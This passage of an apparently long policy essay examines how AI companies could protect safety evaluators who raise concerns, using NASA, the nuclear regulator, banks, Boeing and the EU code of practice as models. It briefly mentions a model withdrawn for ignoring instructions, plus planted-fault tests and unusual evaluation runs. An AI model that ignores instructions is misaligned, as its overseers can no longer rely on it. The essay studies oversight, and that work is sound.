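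Bank risk officers' standing rose after the financial crisis. Treasury & Risk's *Bank Risk Officers Earn Big Bucks* (2011) reports that a chief risk officer's pay at a large institution could reach $10 million, compared with $500,000 in 2001. Five years before the article, chief risk officers typically reported to nobody higher than the chief financial officer. More senior risk officers are harder to ignore, but someone paid $10 million a year also has a lot to lose by annoying the chief executive.

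### NASA's second chain of command

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam had struck its wing during launch. Engineers asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers turned the requests down. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote a strongly worded email about the decision and showed it to colleagues, but did not send it to the managers because he did not want to jump the chain of command.

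The board that investigated the Columbia space shuttle accident found that engineers had been expected to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe. Much of the safety staff's budget also came from the shuttle programme they were supposed to check. The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by NASA's headquarters, that would control the technical requirements and decide all exceptions to them. The authority would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

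NASA now has separate authorities for engineering, safety, and crew health. Each has its own reporting line from the individual project up to the head of the agency, parallel to the project managers' line. A project manager who wants to depart from a technical requirement needs the agreement of the authority responsible for it, and the project doesn't control that authority's budget.

Anyone on a project who disagrees with a decision can also register a formal dissent. The two sides jointly write down which facts they agree on, where they differ and what each recommends, then take the document to the next level of management. If the dissenter is still not satisfied, the matter can go up to the administrator, who runs NASA. A project manager who thinks it best for the project may carry on in the meantime, but must tell the next level of the technical authority.

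In an early test in 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief safety officer both voted against launching the second shuttle flight after the accident, because foam might again break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They accepted his decision because the crew could take refuge in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, and the flight went well. Scolese's refusal made Griffin take personal responsibility for a known risk. It did not end Scolese's career, since he ran the agency for some months in 2009.

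The shuttle's later record is only weak evidence that it became safer. It lost two crews in its first 113 flights and none in the next 22. At the earlier loss rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about 67%.

NASA has also loosened the original design. At first the chief engineer gave authority directly to named specialists around the agency. By 2007 that authority passed through the directors of NASA's centres, who also want their centres to win and keep projects. In July 2025, during deep cuts to the agency, nearly 300 current and former employees signed a public letter, some anonymously, and framed it as a formal dissent. Among other things, they objected to changing the technical authority for any reason other than safety, and warned that a culture of silence was returning. NASA had about 18,000 staff and the letter covered policy as well as safety, so we can't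 tell from it how many engineers now hesitate to use the process.

### Differing opinions at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) protects dissent among its own staff, who inspect and license power stations. It adopted a formal process for handling it in 1980, the year after the accident at Three Mile Island. One of its inspectors, James Creswell, had spent more than a year trying to interest his superiors in a similar incident at another plant, and met two of the commissioners only six days before the accident.

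An employee who disagrees with an agency decision or an established position on safety can submit a differing professional opinion in writing. A panel of usually three people who were not involved in the decision then reviews it. The employee can suggest names for one of the places on the panel. The panel reports to a senior manager, who must give a written decision with reasons. The employee can appeal to the agency's top official below the commissioners, and can also ask the agency to publish the file.

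A separate process covers documents the agency has not yet issued. An employee asked to approve a draft can refuse and attach her reasons, and the managers responsible must answer her in writing before the document is issued. She can't veto the document, but her objection stays with it.

The process considers dissenting views carefully but does much less to protect dissenters' careers. Reviews by the agency and surveys by its inspector general have repeatedly found staff who believed that raising a differing view had harmed them, for example through a lower rating, a missed promotion or exclusion from work. These are perceptions, and a statistical comparison of dissenters' careers with their colleagues' would be weak evidence because only a handful of people submit a formal opinion in most years. The complaints are still plausible, because an employee's usual manager continues to appraise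 her while a panel decides whether that manager was wrong.

Staff sometimes raise concerns outside the internal process. In 2016 seven of the agency's electrical engineers petitioned it as private citizens over a flaw in the power supply of nearly every American nuclear plant. The public petition required a response, as the internal process would have, but it also drew outside attention to the agency's answer.

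The agency's independence has since come under pressure. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, and in June he dismissed one of the commissioners without giving a cause. A review of a differing opinion can take several months, which is now a larger share of the time available, so managers have more reason to hope that nobody requests one.

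### What the four arrangements have in common

Four protections recur in these industries: an appraiser from outside the team being checked, pay that doesn't depend on the product, access to the top of the organisation and a written answer to dissent. On paper, only NASA's technical authorities have all four.

| Arrangement | Separate appraiser | Pay or budget unlinked to the product | Access to the top | Written answer |
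|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's certification staff | Since 2021, but not fully in practice | Partly, since Boeing sets their salaries | Ombudsperson and the FAA | Not reliably |
| Bank risk and compliance staff | Usually, with a board committee for senior officers in Europe | Yes, from the business they oversee | Board risk committee, for the risk chief | Not generally required |
| NASA's technical authorities | Yes, through their own chain | Yes, from the project | Up to the administrator | Yes |
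| Nuclear regulator's staff | No, the ordinary manager | Yes, on government salaries | Appeal to the top official below the commissioners | Yes |

The experience of the nuclear regulator's staff shows that written answers to dissent and fixed government pay don't make staff feel safe dissenting if the manager who lost the argument still writes their appraisal. Boeing's experience shows that an appraiser can easily be separate in name only. To judge an engineer's work, a new supervisor in another building has to ask someone who sees it every day, and that is often the old supervisor.

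Of the four, a written answer takes the fewest resources to provide and may also be the easiest to keep. It takes a manager an afternoon, whereas a separate chain of command costs salaries every year and produces no visible results while things go well. Boeing's panel found that employees who reported a concern often never learned what happened to it, and the panel asked the company to tell them.

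## Would these arrangements work in an AI company?

Any AI company could adopt the protections that NASA or the banks use, but those protections might not work as well there. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, guard their model designs closely and mostly need no licence to launch. There is also no agreed way to measure the harm a model might do. Releases come fast, so every delay looks serious. If a model stays a company's best for six months, two extra weeks of testing use up 8% of that time. For an airliner that stays on sale for 20 years, the same delay would use up 0.2%.

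### What AI companies do now

It is unclear who appraises the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or whether anyone's bonus or promotion there depends on safety. Anthropic's stock-market listing may reveal a little, since listed American companies must disclose how they pay their top executives, but those rules don't cover lower-ranking staff such as an evaluation lead.

The published safety frameworks give some idea of who could check the people in charge. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while Microsoft, G42 and Cohere got 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the 12 scored 0% on internal audit, and the frameworks often didn't make clear who could veto a decision. These scores cover public promises, so a company may have better arrangements than its framework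 suggests.

Microsoft has disclosed more, though about cybersecurity rather than dangerous AI models. In 2024 a US government review board called its security culture "inadequate", according to Computing's *Microsoft vows to overhaul security, tie executive pay to performance*. Microsoft then made security part of every employee's performance review. The technology news site GeekWire reported that these reviews affect bonuses but that Microsoft did not say by how much. For senior executives, a third of the individual-performance part of the bonus would depend on a board committee's review of their cybersecurity work, with advice from an independent third party, according to ITPro's *Microsoft was slammed for its lax cyber security practices*.

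Microsoft disclosed in its 2025 report to shareholders how much security affected the pay of its chief executive, Satya Nadella. Security determined 10% of his cash bonus. The board scored him at 140% out of a possible 200% on security, which earned him about $1.05 million. His share award, with a target value of $50 million, depended on revenue growth and on how Microsoft's shares performed against those of other large companies. If he met his revenue targets, moving the shares from the 60th to the 70th percentile in that comparison would add $12.5 million, nearly twelve times what he earned for security. The board justified his security score mostly by describing efforts, such as devoting the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security.

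Nadella's total pay fell from $96.4 million to $90.6 million the following year. Multiplayer.it's *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella* attributes the shortfall in his bonus to lower revenue from Xbox, Microsoft's games business.

It is hard to tell whether the new reviews and bonuses made Microsoft more secure. Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus* reports that 50,000 employees took part in security training. In one progress report, Microsoft classed 5 of its 28 security objectives as nearly complete and 12 as having made significant progress. By Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three objectives had reached their target, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress. Microsoft judged its own progress, and 34,000 engineers would probably have improved something even if their reviews hadn't covered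 security. The figures also don't show whether employees raised more concerns.

### What the EU's code of practice asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign it promise to promote a "healthy risk culture", for example by giving the staff who assess serious risks enough independence, and the right incentives, to assess them without bias.

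Because this is only an example, a company could sign the code, pay its evaluation lead a bonus for every launch and point to other signs of a healthy culture, such as an anonymous survey in which staff said they felt comfortable raising concerns. Another of the code's examples is that the company does not retaliate against people who report serious risks to the authorities, including through "negative evaluations". That example would not cover an evaluation lead whose manager marked her down for going to the safety committee.

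The code is firmer about separating roles. Under the code, a large company can count on having divided its responsibilities properly only if, among other things, the executive who monitors serious risks does not also run research or product development. One OpenAI vice president's title covers both research and safety, though the company may have given the monitoring role to someone else. The code does not specify who appraises the monitoring executive or sets their pay.

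Signing the code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed all of it, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not listed as a signatory. The AI Act's duties are binding, but a company may show that it meets them by means other than the code. A regulator could therefore question a signatory about its risk culture but would struggle to object to a particular bonus.

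### A separate appraiser

Burris's experiments and complaints from the nuclear regulator's staff suggest that the head of product should have no say in the evaluation lead's rating. Instead, a board committee could appraise the head of safety, and she could appraise her own team.

The committee would struggle to judge the work. A director who meets the head of safety four times a year can't tell whether 3 odd runs out of 200 deserve two weeks of testing and, like Boeing's new supervisors, would have to rely on someone closer to the work. Outside specialists would be more independent, but few people understand these tests, and many of them work for competitors or for evaluators who want the company's business. Each year, two specialists could re-examine ten of the team's reports, chosen at random. They could judge whether the tests were sound and the conclusions followed without knowing which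 launches were late.

A separate safety team may also hear of fewer faults, because engineers mention odd results to the people they work beside. Suppose a safety team that works closely with the engineers hears of ten serious faults a year but dares to escalate only five. If a separate team escalates 90% of the faults it hears of, but hears of only six, it escalates about five, and the company gains almost nothing. If it heard of nine, it would escalate about eight.

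A company should therefore change who rates the safety team without moving its desks or cutting its access to models. The European code could help. Boards of companies that sign it must make sure that staff responsible for serious risks get suitable information, money and computing power. The companies must also tell the EU's AI Office what access their internal evaluators had. Outsiders can also recover some of the lost information. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* cites research suggesting that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management.

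### Fixed or deferred pay

Prendergast's model and the banking rules both support making safety staff's pay independent of the product. But changing the bonus alone would achieve much less at an AI company than at a bank. If the evaluation lead earns a $300,000 salary, a $60,000 bonus and $400,000 in shares each year, tying her bonus to the quality of her tests would affect only 8% of her pay, and more than half would still depend on the company's value.

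The company could give her the $400,000 in cash, or in a fund that holds shares in many companies. This would remove most of her financial stake in the launch. But if the company's value then tripled, a colleague with the same grant in shares would receive $1.2 million a year while she still got $400,000. Good researchers might choose to build models rather than test them. The company would have to offer safety staff more cash to make up for this, and it would have to guess how much.

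Deferred pay makes more sense for the leaders who decide on launches than for safety staff, whose unvested shares already tie them to the company. A bank can cancel a trader's bonus when his deals lose money, but an AI company would need a different trigger, an event that everyone recognised as harm. It could use the critical safety incidents that California requires developers to report.

The rule would need careful wording. Suppose an executive has $2 million in deferred pay and a fault has a 10% chance of causing such an incident. If he loses the money only if somebody warned him, a warning costs him $200,000 on average, so he will prefer not to hear it. If he loses the money either way, a warning gives him a chance to fix the fault and keep it. He would still have a reason to argue that an incident didn't count, so someone else would have to decide.

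Critics of safety targets say staff will game them, and simple targets are easy to game. A team rewarded for having few incidents, for example, can define incidents narrowly. A target based on finding planted faults would be harder to game. If engineers secretly put ten faults into test versions of a model and the safety team finds seven, it probably finds very roughly 70% of similar faults. Managers could then distinguish a team that found two of two faults from one that found two of ten. But planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones, so the result should count for only part of a rating.

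### Protection from dismissal

Ujhelyi's model suggests that safety staff need the most protection where the board rarely challenges the chief executive. A company could appoint its head of safety for five years and let the chief executive dismiss her only with the board's consent.

The main objection is that this could protect people who leak secrets or do poor work. If the three researchers OpenAI dismissed had given away its model designs, tenure would have let them keep access to its most valuable secrets. In the statement that Financial Express quotes, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that they could not do their work "without a high degree of trust". They also promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, but staff outside the investigation can't check whether they keep that promise.

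The researchers' public posts don't establish why OpenAI fired them. On September 11, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The day before, Balesni had put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. OpenAI didn't dismiss them immediately, which fits its claim that speaking out was not the reason, but they had lost their jobs by early October.

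An independent panel could deal with much of this problem. The company would suspend an accused employee's access to secrets immediately but keep paying her while two or three outsiders read the messages and the rules. If the review took 90 days, about $100,000 of the evaluation lead's shares would vest during that time. If the panel found that she had leaked secrets, the company could dismiss her, and her colleagues would have good reason to believe the company's explanation. The same panel could review dismissals for poor work, giving most weight to complaints that managers had recorded before the employee raised her concern.

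The panel members might leak secrets themselves. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* cites a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The paper recommends logging which files reviewers open and making them read the most sensitive documents in secure rooms, which reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

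A chief executive who can't dismiss the head of safety can still close her team or deny it computing power, as the history of OpenAI's superalignment team shows. The head of safety's protection would have to cover her team's budget as well as her job. A fixed term has an advantage over permanent tenure in a field that changes this quickly, because the company can replace someone who no longer understands its models.

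### A reward for early warnings

In Levitt and Snyder's model, a company that rewards launches has a reason to pay for warnings too. It could pay for warnings that later tests confirm, but at an AI company the leaders who want to launch may also decide whether those tests happen. If they refuse to give the evaluation lead her two weeks for testing, she can't earn the payment. The company could avoid this by promising to run the tests after the launch and pay her if they confirm the fault.

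An award for reporting faults would also need a fair definition of a fault, since a determined tester can make almost any model misbehave. The company could pay only for faults that another team can reproduce on ordinary tasks. Even then, two engineers who would normally compare odd results might each keep quiet to claim the award alone, so the company should share it among everyone who contributed.

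A reward may have more effect on engineers outside the safety team, because looking for dangers isn't their job. The evaluation lead already has to look for them, and the research on rewards suggests that a small payment would motivate her little more than her sense of duty already does. The Punjab experiment suggests that the power to start her own tests would have more effect than a payment.

### Hiring for independence

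The research on civil servants suggests that someone other than the chief executive should help choose safety staff. Recruitment is harder for an AI company that hires people for their commitment to its mission. A safety researcher who believes in that mission may care a great deal about preventing harm. But if she thinks the world is safer when her own company leads, she may also believe that a two-week delay helps a less careful competitor, and could keep quiet about a concern for that reason rather than out of fear.

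Commitment to a mission can also make people speak up. Leike and the three dismissed researchers all urged OpenAI to give safety more weight, and people like them may be the most willing to object when leaders seem to depart from the mission. So a company can look for commitment to safety when hiring, but it should check that applicants don't confuse this with loyalty to the chief executive. It could ask an applicant to describe a decision she opposed, then call the manager who made it.

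Using safety experts from other fields, as Robinson suggests, would also help because an AI company has less power over their careers. An engineer with 15 years in nuclear safety, for example, has a reputation outside AI and could go back to her old industry. But she would need months to learn how the models work, and in the meantime the people building them might find her warnings easier to dismiss.

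None of this lasts by itself. An independent recruit gradually acquires shares, friends at the company and a manager whose good opinion she needs.

### Do companies yield because they fear losing staff?

Skilled AI researchers are scarce, so they can threaten to leave. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that this is partly why public criticism of AI companies works. He thinks companies fear that staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and recruit talented people. He does not test this explanation, and he is campaigning for more such criticism.

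One of Wiblin's examples is Anthropic's draft federal AI bill. Under the draft, the federal government could stop the training of a dangerous model only if the commerce secretary persuaded a single court in Washington. After heavy criticism online, chief executive Dario Amodei admitted that Anthropic could have handled it better, and the company said it would rewrite the section that overrides state laws. According to Wiblin, it had still not agreed to let states halt training themselves. Anthropic also had to consider politicians and the public, so we can't tell how much its own staff influenced these concessions.

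Other cases suggest that staff have the most influence when many of them want the same thing. OpenAI's board backed down in 2023 when about 95% of the staff demanded Altman's return. In October 2026, Google promised not to enforce the lifetime ban on criticism in some Google DeepMind contracts, after two former researchers publicised it and dozens of current staff discussed it. However, when Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, the company closed their team, and its executives kept to their schedule when only two employees warned them about testing.

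A company that considers only its schedule would behave this way. If losing the evaluation lead would delay it by a week and running the tests she asked for would delay it by two, it will let her leave. If 20 engineers would leave with her and set the company back three months, it will run the tests. The people who build models therefore have most of the influence, and a safety employee may have to persuade them before she can use it.

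Unvested shares also weaken a safety employee's threat to leave, because the company knows how much money she would lose. A competitor might compensate a star model-builder for lost shares, but it has less reason to do so for someone known for delaying launches. If she leaves, the company loses someone who would raise objections. Staff can also use their influence against safety, or at least against a board that has just acted on a complaint, as happened at OpenAI in 2023.

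### The launch in six days

The evaluation lead has $1 million in unvested shares and $600,000 in vested ones. Suppose escalating the fault carries a 5% risk of dismissal and a one-in-three risk of a poor rating that costs her a $60,000 share grant. Her expected loss is $70,000. As in the earlier example, her concern has a 20% chance of being right and, if it is, escalating it has a 30% chance of getting the fault fixed. A fix would prevent a scandal that would cut the value of her shares by a fifth, or $320,000, so her expected gain is $19,200.

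A separate appraiser might cut the risk of a poor rating to 10%, and requiring board approval for dismissals might cut the risk of being dismissed to 1%.

| Arrangements | Expected loss | Expected gain | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $70,000 | $19,200 | −$50,800 |
| Separate appraiser | $56,000 | $19,200 | −$36,800 |
| Board must agree to dismissal | $30,000 | $19,200 | −$10,800 |
| Both | $16,000 | $19,200 | +$3,200 |
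| Both, but leaders fix a real fault only 10% of the time | $16,000 | $6,400 | −$9,600 |

The figures are invented, but the last row describes a real difficulty. The chief executive has publicly promised a date, and protecting the safety employee gives him no reason to listen to her. He would have a reason if he stood to lose deferred pay after an incident, or if he had to answer her in writing and expected an investigator to read his answer.

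The chief executive will also find it easier to give her the two weeks if he has another model ready, because he can still keep his launch date. In autumn 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had found unreliable and prone to ignoring instructions. At its annual developer event, it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, an updated version of a different model, as The Standard reports.

If the company has signed the European code and plans to sell the model in Europe, it must also send the AI Office a report, normally by launch day. The report must include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. Five random samples from 200 runs have only about a 7% chance of including any of the 3 odd ones, but the company must also hand over any runs that materially help to explain a serious risk. If her manager removed the three runs from her draft, she could tell the AI Office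 that the document was incomplete, which is much easier to show than that a launch was unwise.

External pressure could still defeat these arrangements. A board as anxious about the launch as the chief executive may agree to dismiss her, or let him waive the company's rules for that launch. An outside assessor with the right to publish any waiver would make it harder to waive the rules quietly, but the company would have to grant that right before the launch was in doubt.
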